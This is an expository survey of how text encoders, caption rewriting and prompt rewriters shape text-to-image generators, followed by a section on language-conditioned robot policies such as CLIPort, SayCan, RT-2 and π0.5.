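A system that treats a sentence as a bag of words cannot tell "a red cube on a blue cube" from "a blue cube on a red cube", because both contain the same words. CLIP's text encoder often behaves almost like such a system, since matching captions to pictures during training seldom required more than the nouns.

Two sets of tests from 2022 made the weakness well known. In Winoground, Thrush and colleagues gave models two pictures and two captions with the same words in different orders, and checked whether the models could match them up. A pure bag-of-words model gives both captions the same score for any picture, so it can only guess. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models could detect reordered words in a caption. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that CLIP struggled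 with the kind of distinction Winoground tests and was largely insensitive to word order.

These tests used CLIP to score captions, with one embedding for the whole text. A generator with cross-attention uses a separate embedding for each token, which may preserve more of the sentence. Still, generators built on CLIP had similar trouble. DALL-E 2, for example, mixed up the colours of two cubes. Developers tried to fix this by using other models to write more explicit captions and prompts, and by replacing CLIP's text encoder with larger language models.

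### Captions that spell everything out

Web captions seldom describe how objects are arranged, such as which cube is on top of another. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026), a report on an image generator of the same name, describes these captions as often short and vague, and sometimes wrong. A caption like "my desk this morning" doesn't help a generator learn what arrangement of objects "on top of" refers to.

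OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 (2023) on detailed image captions written by a model. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a fully open image generator, credits DALL-E 3 and the earlier Parti with showing that such captions substantially improve a generator. Most developers have since adopted such captions.

Lens used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to describe about 800 million pictures in an average of 109 words each. One caption, for a picture of a golf bag against a sunset, includes the number of clubs, the height of the sun, the order of the colours in the sky and the strip of sand along the bottom. To test whether such detail helps, Lens trained three small generators on the same 130 million pictures, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions and one with an even mixture. The generator trained only on detailed captions did best on GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts built from templates.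 GenEval's software detects the objects in each generated picture and checks their number, colour and position.

The quality of the descriptions matters too. Zeng and colleagues captioned the same pictures with five vision-language models, and the choice of captioning model substantially affected the generators they trained. This is unsurprising, since a generator is unlikely to learn to count objects from captions that give the wrong number.

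Long captions had a side effect. A generator trained only on paragraphs did badly when a user typed a few words. Zeng and colleagues measured this by training generators on different mixtures of long and short captions, then giving them GenEval's prompts in three forms:

| Long captions in training | Original short prompt | Same prompt repeated 12 times | Prompt expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
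| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating the prompt nearly tripled the GenEval score of the generator trained only on long captions, even though repetition adds no information. That generator could evidently draw much of what GenEval tests, but it had never trained on prompts of only a few words. Expanding the prompt worked better than repeating it, and even helped the generator trained only on short captions.

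### Rewriting the prompt before generation

Many systems now pass the user's prompt through a language model before it reaches the generator. For the expanded prompts in the table, Zeng and colleagues instructed a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to turn each prompt into a descriptive paragraph while keeping every item the prompt mentioned. They also print a much longer set of instructions with worked examples. In one example, "A purple wine glass and a black apple" becomes a paragraph with the glass on the left, the apple on the right, a clear gap between them and a blurred, neutral background.

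The user asked for none of that layout. The rewriter added details that the image generator would otherwise have filled in. It also put each colour in its own sentence next to its object, which makes a mix-up less likely. A service may not show the user the rewritten prompt, so the user may not know where the layout came from.

Some of the gain may come from pictures that are easier to grade. The longer instructions include "Object Detectability" as an aim and specify gaps between objects so that detection software can separate them. GenEval uses such software, so a picture of two overlapping animals might fail the test even if it would satisfy a person.

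Lens calls its rewriter the Reasoner. It is a separate language model, so developers can replace it without retraining the generator. The team also improved the Reasoner's instructions without any training. They gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, the current instructions and a written summary of failed pictures, asked it for better instructions, and repeated the process. The generator itself was the same in every row of this table:

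| Reasoner | GenEval | OneIG (varied prompts) | LongText (writing in pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.532 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.820 | 0.522 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.871 | 0.546 | 0.922 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights | 0.874 | 0.559 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.930 | 0.557 | 0.937 |

The smallest rewriter made the results worse on all three tests, so a longer prompt alone does not help a generator like this one. GPT-5.5 was far ahead on GenEval but not on OneIG, where the much smaller GPT-OSS matched it.

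Prompt rewriting also makes generators harder to compare. Without a Reasoner, Lens scores 0.843 on GenEval, below the 0.868 that *Lens* lists for Alibaba's much larger Qwen-Image. When GPT-5.5 rewrites the prompts for both, Lens scores 0.930 and Qwen-Image 0.926. A published score may therefore depend as much on the language model that rewrites the prompt as on the generator.

A rewriter that works only from the prompt can't predict which mistakes the generator will make. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example in which one model, BAGEL, both generates an image and checks it. BAGEL drew five apples when asked for four, but counted them correctly when shown the picture.

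Their system, UniReasoner, uses this ability before it generates the final picture. A language model first produces a rough draft of the picture as a sequence of tokens. It compares the draft with the prompt and writes a critique, such as a note that an object is missing. A diffusion model then generates the picture from the prompt, the draft and the critique. The team trained the diffusion model on flawed drafts, so it learned to correct a draft instead of simply copying it. These drafts were at first degraded copies of pictures, and later pictures from another generator that matched their prompts badly.

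With the same diffusion model, SANA, this raised the GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.88. Counting rose from 0.78 to 0.90, position from 0.62 to 0.83, and matching attributes to objects from 0.57 to 0.72. The result doesn't separate the effect of the written critique from that of the draft, which is a kind of picture. It does suggest that many errors in counting and position don't come from misunderstanding the prompt, since a language model can often spot them afterwards.

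### Text encoders after Imagen

Imagen showed in 2022 that a large text encoder trained only on text could do better than CLIP's. Developers then used both kinds together for a while. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) uses T5's largest encoder along with two CLIP encoders. FLUX.1 (2024) uses T5 for the individual tokens and CLIP for one embedding that summarises the prompt. FLUX.2 (2025) replaced both with general language models, and its small version, Klein, uses Qwen3.

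Qwen-Image encodes prompts with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice: Qwen2.5-VL has already learned to relate language to pictures, it is nearly as good at language as a text-only model, and it also accepts pictures, so the same generator can edit a user's photo. Qwen-Image's successor uses a newer vision-language model and takes instructions of up to about 1,000 tokens, far more than CLIP's text encoder accepts.

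Qwen-Image uses a chatbot as its text encoder, so it wraps each prompt in a chat format, with a fixed instruction before the prompt and markers after it that close the user's message and open the assistant's reply. The system discards the embeddings of the instruction but passes on those of the prompt and the markers. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies these markers. They contain no words from the prompt, but in a language model that reads from left to right, each token's embedding can draw on everything before it. Because the markers come last, their embeddings can hold information about the whole prompt, and the paper's title suggests that they do.

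The image networks also changed. Older diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, and took in the prompt through cross-attention. Newer ones are mostly diffusion transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and Lens put the text tokens and image patches into one sequence, with separate weights for each kind. The text embeddings then change from layer to layer inside the generator, so the generator itself can compute how the words relate. Zeng and colleagues compared three designs and found that this one gave the best results for its size.

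### Which encoder is best?

Comparisons of text encoders disagree, partly because they change other things besides the encoder. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators with different encoders and scored them on GenAI-Bench, where a vision-language model judges whether a picture fits its prompt. The generator with UMT5, a multilingual relative of T5, scored 54.7, while those with the language model Qwen3-8B and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.4 and 71.2. On this evidence, a modern language model is much better than UMT5, but training it on pictures as well makes little difference.

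How the generator gets its embeddings from the encoder mattered more than the choice between those two Qwen models. A transformer produces a new embedding for each token at every layer, and developers often use only the last. Li and colleagues also tried an average over all N layers,

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

where h_i is the embedding at layer i and LayerNorm puts all the layers on a common scale. This raised the score with Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 71.2 to 75.5. Their own encoder, a version of Qwen3-VL that they trained further on questions about pictures and read with learned weights for the layers, reached 77.4.

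Zeng and colleagues got a different ranking. The best encoders in i1's tests were T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2, recent models with T5's general design. Their generator scored 84.7 with T5Gemma-2B and 82.3 with Qwen3-VL-2B on DPG-Bench, a set of long descriptive prompts. FG-CLIP 2, a modern version of CLIP, did worse than the T5Gemma models. Larger versions of the same encoder were not reliably better. The two studies don't necessarily conflict over T5's design, because UMT5 is older and Li and colleagues trained their generator only on its last layer. When they separately tested encoders on text alone, averaging the layers raised UMT5's score from 44.6% to 51.4%, but it still trailed the language models.

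Zeng and colleagues then asked why combining several encoders helps, as in Stable Diffusion 3. Between the encoder and the generator sits an adapter, a small network that converts the embeddings into a form the generator can use. Adding an encoder usually adds an adapter too. They separated the two effects by feeding the same T5Gemma embeddings in twice:

| Text input | DPG-Bench | LongText |
|---|---|---|
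| T5Gemma, small adapter | 84.66 | 0.211 |
| T5Gemma plus FG-CLIP 2 | 85.72 | 0.285 |
| T5Gemma twice, one shared adapter | 84.93 | 0.225 |
| T5Gemma twice, two separate adapters | 85.09 | 0.309 |
| T5Gemma once, larger adapter | 86.33 | 0.414 |

A second copy of the same embeddings adds no new information, but with its own adapter it improved writing about as much as a different encoder did. A larger adapter on a single encoder beat every combination in the table. Adding similar capacity on the image side helped much less, so model size alone doesn't explain the benefit. The generator was probably failing to use much of what T5Gemma already supplied.

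The Lens team compared GPT-OSS with three sizes of Qwen3 and chose GPT-OSS. They report that stronger language models sped up training, made images match the prompt more closely, and let a generator trained only on English captions follow prompts in other languages, including Chinese and French.

### Taking the context out

A good text encoder gives "red" a different embedding in "a red cube on a blue cube" than in "a red sunset". Developers had assumed that generators depend on this context. Spingarn and colleagues tested the assumption by removing it from the embeddings and leaving everything else about the generator unchanged. For the word "red" in "a red cube", their method works like this:

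1. Note that "red" is the second token.
2. Collect other sentences in which "red" is also the second token.
3. Run each sentence through the text encoder and keep only the embedding for "red".
4. Average these embeddings and put the result in place of the original.

Writing E(s)_i for the embedding at position i of sentence s, and S for the n collected sentences, the replacement for word w is

$$\bar{e}(w, i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in S} E(s)_i$$

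The other words in those sentences vary, so their influence should mostly average out, leaving the word's identity and position, which are the same in every sentence. When a word consists of several tokens, such as "cu" and "be" for "cube", the team used only sentences containing the whole word. They also checked that embeddings record position, and could recover the exact position of most of 230,000 sampled tokens from the embedding alone.

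They also tried two cruder versions. A bag of words leaves out word positions. A bag of tokens also leaves out which tokens belong to the same word, so "housework" and "workhouse" become the same pair of tokens.

The team generated pictures with and without context and showed each pair, with its prompt, to the vision-language model Gemma 3, which judged whether one picture fitted the prompt significantly better and, if so, which. In the table below, the first figure is the share of comparisons in which the picture made without context was no worse, and the figure in brackets is the same share for the picture made with full context. The two shares overlap because both include ties.

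| Generator | DrawBench | GenEval | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 63% (72%) | 69% (74%) | 71% (78%) |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 56% (79%) | 74% (82%) | 65% (82%) |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 54% (85%) | 67% (97%) | 67% (91%) |

Spingarn and colleagues summarise the first figures as at least 65% on most tests, which is true for GenEval and COCO but not for DrawBench's harder prompts. Even so, the pictures made without context were surprisingly good. The generators could handle pairs of prompts such as a white box on a black box and the reverse, although no embedding recorded which colour went with which box. They must have relied on word order. For "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", FLUX.1's attention to "green" was spread over the picture at first and settled on the backpack as generation went on.

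However, "no worse" is a generous measure because it includes ties, and the team told the judge to declare a tie when both pictures were poor. Two failures therefore count in favour of removing context. The measure also doesn't show how one-sided the other comparisons can be. On GenEval, Gemma preferred FLUX.2's pictures with full context in 33% of comparisons and those without it in only 3%. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 31% and 27%.

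GenEval's own scoring avoids this problem because it checks each picture separately. Without context, Stable Diffusion 3's score went from 66.0 to 63.9 and FLUX.1's from 70.4 to 70.7. FLUX.2's score fell from 82.3 to 71.3, about the same as FLUX.1's. It fell from 92.7 to 58.9 on prompts for two objects, and from 66.8 to 49.5 on giving each object the right attributes. So the finding is solid for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which use T5 and CLIP encoders, and much weaker for FLUX.2, which uses a modern language model.

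A small study with 25 participants gave results closer to the headline. They saw no significant advantage either way for 63% of 30 DrawBench prompts and 60% of 30 GenEval prompts. Their remaining preferences leaned towards full context, by 20% to 16% on DrawBench and 25% to 14% on GenEval.

### Where context was needed

Removing context did the most harm when prompts asked for writing in the picture. On these prompts, Gemma rated the pictures made without context at least as good as those made with it in only 27% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 3, 37% for FLUX.1 and 24% for FLUX.2. Spingarn and colleagues trace this to quotation marks. An encoder gives "cat" in quotation marks a different embedding from cat without them, which presumably makes the generator write the word instead of drawing the animal. Averaging over ordinary sentences removes this difference.

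Long prompts were also harder. On DPG-Bench the rates were 47% for Stable Diffusion 3, 57% for FLUX.1 and 42% for FLUX.2. Removing position as well lowered the rates to between 14% and 19%. A longer description has more possible pairings of objects and adjectives, so the generator has more to work out from word order. Prompt rewriting makes prompts longer, so it may make generators more dependent on context than tests with short prompts suggest.

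On DrawBench, the older generators' pictures made without context matched or beat those made with it in only 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets depend on the text encoder to interpret the sentence, while diffusion transformers can interpret it themselves.

That may be right, but 0.2% seems too low for a loss of context alone. A generator given only the individual words should still draw a dog when the prompt mentions one. The two older models produced pictures that resembled one another and had nothing to do with the prompts. It seems more likely that they couldn't use the averaged embeddings at all, perhaps because these were too unlike the ones they were trained on. The team also trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on pictures of coloured shapes with the same T5 encoder, which is a fairer comparison.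 Without context, the U-Net was no worse in 26% of comparisons and the transformer in 68%.

### How "above" becomes a place in the picture

If a generator can interpret word order, some part of it must turn "above" into a location. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, found such parts by training generators on a task simple enough to analyze. Each picture contained a red shape and a blue shape on a grey background, and its caption placed one relative to the other in one of eight directions, as in "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The generators received the prompt only through cross-attention.

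The team trained the same kind of generator with several text inputs. One was T5 and another was CLIP. For a third, they gave each token a fixed vector of random numbers and added a signal for its position. These vectors contain no knowledge of language and no context, so the generator had to learn from the pictures what each one stood for. A fourth version left out the position signal. After training, they also tested prompts with a small change that had not appeared in training, the word "the" in front of the second shape:

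| Text input | Right colour on each shape | Right arrangement | Right arrangement with "the" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, no position | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Random vectors with position | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| CLIP | 77% | 76% | 78% |
| T5 | 82% | 81% | 50% |

The generator in the first row, which was given a true bag of words, drew the right colours and shapes about as often as the others but couldn't reliably combine or place them. Random vectors with a position signal did as well as T5. CLIP did nearly as well, despite its poor reputation on word order, which suggests that its token embeddings contain more information about the sentence than its matching scores reflect.

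Transformers run several attention calculations side by side in each layer, and each of these is called a head. In the generator with random vectors, Wang and colleagues found that two heads did most of the work:

1. The relation head connects the word for the arrangement to positions in the picture. For "above", its scores rise smoothly towards the top. It is active from the very first step, when the picture is still pure noise, and it marks the places where the first shape should go.
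2. The object head uses those marks. It connects each marked position to the word for the right shape, so that "square" affects one area and "circle" the other. It becomes active some steps later.

Disabling the relation head's access to the relation words cut the accuracy of arrangements from 67% to 33%. Disabling the object head's access to the shape words cut the accuracy of shapes from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. The team also added the relation head's output to the position signals and gave the result to the object head. This was enough to make the object head connect the marked places to "square", which is good evidence that the object head depends on the marks.

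The generator with T5, by contrast, hardly lost accuracy when the team hid the word for the arrangement from it. Hiding the second shape word lowered the scores for shape, colour matching and arrangement by 50%. T5's self-attention had already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into that word's embedding, so the embedding of "triangle" in "red square is above blue triangle" also carried the information that something belonged above the triangle.

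Wang and colleagues confirmed this by editing the embedding. They estimated which part of it stood for each direction, subtracted the part for "lower left" and added a larger amount of the part for "lower right". The shapes moved to the lower right and kept their colours.

This route explains why a single added "the" had such a large effect. The extra word slightly changes T5's embedding of the shape word that follows it. That change happens to overlap with the parts of the embedding that represent directions, so the generator places the shapes as if the prompt had specified a direction. With the extra word, the first shape ended up an average of 34 pixels to the left of the second across all the test prompts, in pictures 128 pixels wide, compared with under one pixel with the usual wording. The colours stayed on the right shapes, and only the arrangement went wrong.

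A generator trained on more varied captions would have seen "the" many times and would probably have learned to ignore it. The result shows a weakness of one route, but it doesn't show that T5 makes large generators fragile in this way. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a full-size generator, which placed objects with any reliability for only 8 of 30 pairs. On its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the spatial information came mostly from the relation word and partly from the nouns, which resembles a mixture of the two routes.

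### What a better encoder could still add

The result with T5 limits what the context-removal study can prove. Spingarn and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 can usually work without context, but they also make the stronger claim that generators often do not use it. A generator might take the arrangement from the shape word when the embedding supplies it, and from word order when it doesn't. Equally good pictures with and without context would be consistent with either this generator or one that always ignores context.

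The drop for FLUX.2 is similarly ambiguous. The generator may depend on information Qwen3 encodes about the sentence, but averaged embeddings are also unlike anything it was trained on, which could explain some of the drop. Training a generator on position-tagged words from the start would resolve much of this ambiguity. Spingarn and colleagues suggest such training as a way to avoid large text encoders.

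Their results conflict less with the encoder comparisons than they seem to, because the averaged embeddings still came from T5, CLIP or Qwen3 and kept those encoders' information about individual words. A stronger encoder could improve a generator just by representing word meanings better. The Lens team's results in other languages fit this explanation, because a generator trained only on English captions can follow a French prompt if the encoder gives "rouge" an embedding close to that of "red".

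Random vectors matched T5 in Wang's experiments partly because the vocabulary was tiny. A generator can learn what a few dozen vectors mean from 10,000 pictures. Learning a whole language that way would take far more pictures, and rare words might never appear often enough. Even on this small task, the generator learned faster with T5. The Lens generators also learned faster with stronger encoders. So pretrained text models probably help by greatly reducing how much the generator has to learn, even where it could eventually do without them.

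Language models can also help without supplying better embeddings. GPT-5.5 raised Lens's GenEval score by 0.087, though it affects the picture only through the words it writes.

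## How language came to direct robots

A robot policy is a model that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to movements. The observation o typically includes camera pictures and the current positions of the robot's joints. Given o and an instruction ℓ such as "put the cup in the sink", the policy assigns a probability π(a | o, ℓ) to each possible movement a, so it is a conditional generative model that produces movements instead of pixels. The robot makes a movement, takes a new observation and repeats.

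Many policies learn by imitation. People guide the robot through a task, which produces a recording of observations and movements, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movements. With θ for the policy's weights, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big]$$

A policy with no text input needs another way to specify the task. *CLIPort* (2021) gives the example of a robot that packs red pens. Switching it to blue pens meant collecting new demonstrations or giving the policy a picture of the desired result each time. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, needs a reward function that scores the robot's performance, and a good one is hard to design for every task. With text input, one policy can perform many tasks, and demonstrations with red pens can help it learn to pack blue ones.

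Web pages rarely pair a sentence with a robot arm's motor commands, so developers reused models trained on web data, as they had for 3D objects and video.

### Picking and placing with CLIP

CLIPort combines CLIP with Transporter, an existing network for moving things on a table. Transporter reduces every action to two choices, where to pick something up and where to put it down. It uses a view from above that includes depth, so each pixel corresponds to a point in space. Because it doesn't need to identify objects first, it can handle ropes, cloth and piles of beans.

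CLIPort processes each view in two streams:

1. The spatial stream is Transporter's own network. It takes colour and depth, and learns entirely from demonstrations.
2. The semantic stream passes the colour picture through CLIP's image network, whose weights stay fixed. CLIP's text encoder turns the instruction into 1,024 numbers, and new layers multiply a compressed version of these with the image features at every position.
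3. The combined streams give every pixel a score, and the robot picks at the pixel with the highest one.
4. To choose where to place the object, the system cuts out a patch around the picking point and compares its features with the whole scene at 36 rotations.

In ten simulated tasks, scored out of 100 with partial credit for unfinished work, Transporter levelled off at 50 because it had no access to the instruction. The semantic stream, which used CLIP, reached 76 alone, and the two combined exceeded 90. CLIP helped the robot find the right object, but the robot couldn't place it precisely enough with CLIP alone.

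CLIP's knowledge of words did not carry over automatically, though. After 1,000 demonstrations of putting blocks in bowls, CLIPort scored 100 with the colours it had trained on and 25 with new ones such as pink. CLIP must have seen many pink things on the web, but the new layers had never connected its features for pink to an action. Training one policy on all ten tasks raised the score on new colours to 45.8, and including those colours in the other tasks raised it to 75.7. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on only 179 examples succeeded between 55% and 75% of the time on nine tasks, with at most ten trials per task.

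### Choosing a step that the robot can do

CLIPort needs an instruction that describes the movement, and people often don't give one. For example, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't say what the robot should do. A language model can suggest an action, but it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when the robot doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with SayCan, which restricts the language model to skills the robot has already learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge".

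SayCan makes two estimates for every skill. Google's language model PaLM gives the probability p(ℓ | i) that description ℓ is the right next step for instruction i. PaLM doesn't write anything freely here, and only scores the descriptions on the list. A second network looks at the robot's current state s and estimates p(done | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill. If a failed skill makes no progress and a completed one makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), then

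$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell) \propto p(\text{done} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)$$

Suppose someone has reported the spill and the robot cannot yet see a sponge. With invented numbers:

| Skill | Useful | Feasible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| "go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| "pick up the apple" | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

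PaLM's scores alone would have the robot try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying each score by the skill's estimated chance of success ranks "find a sponge" first. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to PaLM's input and scores every skill again. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up is feasible and scores highest. The process ends when "done" scores highest.

SayCan still used rewards, because its feasibility estimate came from reinforcement learning. Every skill had the same reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and success meant doing what the text described. Human raters watched a video of the robot, read the command, and judged whether the robot had carried it out.

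Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose suitable steps for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the feasibility estimate, SayCan chose suitable steps for 67% of the mock-kitchen instructions. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that tested awareness of the current situation. When the low-level policy received the user's words directly, with no language model to break them into steps, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions.

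Because the planner and the policy exchange only text, the team could also swap the planner. When they replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, and kept the robot's skills the same, the robot completed 61% of the instructions. Still, a better planner cannot make up for a missing skill. In another test, with drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

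### Generating a video and inferring the movements

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, put a video generator between the instruction and the movements. Robots differ in their joints and motor commands, but a camera can film any of them, so the team hoped that one video model could plan for many. Their system, UniPi, works as follows:

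1. A diffusion model receives the current camera picture and T5's embeddings of the instruction, and generates a few widely spaced frames of the task being done.
2. Further models fill in the frames between them. The current picture accompanies every frame during generation, which keeps the table and the objects on it consistent.
3. A small inverse-dynamics model infers from the frames which movements would produce them. It trains separately and can use a much smaller dataset.
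4. The robot carries out those movements.

The team tested UniPi in simulation on instructions such as putting a red block to the right of a cyan one, and kept 30% of the instructions out of training. On new instructions about where to place a block, UniPi succeeded 60% of the time, as often as on familiar ones. On left-and-right relations, its success rate fell from 53% on familiar instructions to 46% on new ones. Four other methods succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time on the new placement instructions, but they did nearly as badly on instructions they had trained on (9% to 19%). UniPi's lead over them is therefore little evidence that it can handle new wordings, and its equal success on new and familiar placements is better evidence.

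In the reported experiments, the robot carried out the whole sequence without replanning. World action models, as *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) calls them, still use this idea but connect predictions of future images more closely to the robot's movements.

### Writing movements as tokens

In SayCan, the policies that moved the arm lacked the web training that the language model had. Google DeepMind's July 2023 announcement of RT-2 explains that without such training, robots would need first-hand data for every object, environment, task and situation. RT-2 uses one vision-language model both to interpret the instruction and to control the arm. Google DeepMind named this kind of system a vision-language-action model.

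A vision-language model outputs tokens, so Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, turned each movement into a string of eight numbers. One of their examples is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255":

| Numbers | What they control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to end the task |
| 128, 124, 136 | Change in the hand's position along three axes |
| 121, 158, 111 | Change in its rotation around three axes |
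| 255 | How far the gripper extends |

Each number except the first stands for one of 256 equal steps across the range of possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way (an invented range), each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. The number 128 would then mean no movement along the first axis, 124 would mean about 3 millimetres backwards along the second, and 136 would mean about 6 millimetres forwards along the third.

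One version of RT-2 used PaLI-X, a vision-language model that already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other used PaLM-E, which lacked such tokens, so the team gave new meanings to its 256 least used tokens. For robot examples, the prompt contained a camera picture and asked what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and the correct answer was the string of tokens for that action. Training mixed these examples with captions and picture questions from the models' original training. When RT-2 controls a robot, the software blocks every token that isn't part of a valid movement.

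The robot examples came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Google DeepMind's tests took about 6,000 trials and included RT-1, a much smaller policy trained on the same robot data but not built on a vision-language model. Success rates were:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X | RT-2 with PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
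| New objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| All new objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Symbols, such as "move apple to 3" | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning, such as sums and matching colours | 16% | 46% | 43% |

Web training made no difference on familiar instructions but a large difference on new things. The robot data contained no instructions about numbers or icons, so RT-2 must have learned elsewhere what a "3" or a heart looks like. The transfer also depended on which pretrained model RT-2 was built on, since the PaLM-E version was far worse with symbols but better at arithmetic.

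Generating movements as tokens was a slow way to control a robot arm. The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion weights and produced between one and three movements per second. Later systems still trained on words and movements together, but often generated the movements another way.

### Writing the next step in words

Brohan and colleagues also trained a version of RT-2 for a few hundred more steps to write a short plan before each movement. Given the instruction "I'm hungry", the model output a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, and then the eight numbers. They described some successes but did not measure the effect of adding the plans.

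Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, measured it. Their company, Physical Intelligence, built π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Given a task ℓ such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask ℓ̂ such as "pick up the plate", then generates a short sequence of movements a:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

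The first factor doesn't contain ℓ, so the movements depend on the original request only through the subtask text. The same model produces both the subtask text and the movements. In the first phase of training, it learns movements as tokens, which is efficient. The second phase adds a smaller network that produces them with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns random numbers into movements in ten steps. This is fast enough to send the robot 50 commands per second.

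People labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings. Experts also directed the robot through whole jobs by choosing one subtask after another, and these demonstrations consisted only of words. Black and colleagues then varied how the system chose its subtasks:

- The full model did best, ahead even of an expert human who chose the subtasks.
- A version that had trained on subtask labels but received the overall task directly, without writing anything, was the second-best model.
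- A version with no subtask labels in training was significantly worse.
- GPT-4, choosing from a list of common labels without any training on robot data, did worst.

Much of the benefit therefore came from training on subtask text, and having the model write it out during the task added some more. The expert demonstrations made up only about 11% of the examples of choosing subtasks on mobile robots, but performance fell significantly without them.

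Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, can write in finer detail. In one example, as a humanoid robot packs a bag, the model writes the next step, picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes the motion, such as the left arm moving forward. When a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next text described picking it up with the left hand. People can read this text as the robot works, but it may not describe what determines the robot's movements.

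*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a "sizable improvement" on multi-step tasks when the model wrote these thoughts, compared with the same model with writing turned off. The paper's explanation is that two easier translations replace a hard one. The model first uses its training in language and vision to turn "sort the clothes" into something like "move the gripper to the left", then turns that into motor commands. This test isolates the effect of writing during use better than comparing differently trained models would, but a model trained to write first may be at a disadvantage when it can't.

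On eight longer tasks, the model's own thoughts were not enough. It completed at most 44% of a task on average, whereas adding Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a separate model that plans in words, often brought this near 80%. The planner was a larger model that could also search the web, for example to find out how to sort trash, so the text it wrote was only part of the difference. The team also classified the failures with two different planners:

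| Cause of failure | General model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came from better instructions. With the better planner, failed movements were as common as wrong plans.

### What transferred from the web

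Knowledge of objects and words transferred well to robots. Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-weight RT-2 from random starting weights, and it succeeded on only 9% of tests with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. Starting from PaLI-X's trained weights raised this to 42% when the additional training used only robot data, and to 44% when it also included web data. RT-2's lead over RT-1 was therefore not due to size alone. Web data made a larger difference for the 55-billion-weight model, raising its success rate from 52% to 63%, probably because it kept the model from losing what it had learned earlier.

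Removing web data from π0.5's training made the robot significantly worse at picking up kinds of object it had not trained on, and at choosing the next subtask. In a separate test on whole household tasks, removing the web data made no statistically significant difference.

Web training gave RT-2 no new motions, as Brohan and colleagues acknowledge. The robot did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. Google's *Speaking robot*, another announcement of RT-2, describes the model as having an idea of how to throw away trash without any training on that action. But the robot data included picking things up and placing them in containers, which may be all the action requires. In another setting, a robot that had learned to push blocks moved to the correct object, a pen, but then pushed it off the table because, unlike the blocks, it rolled.

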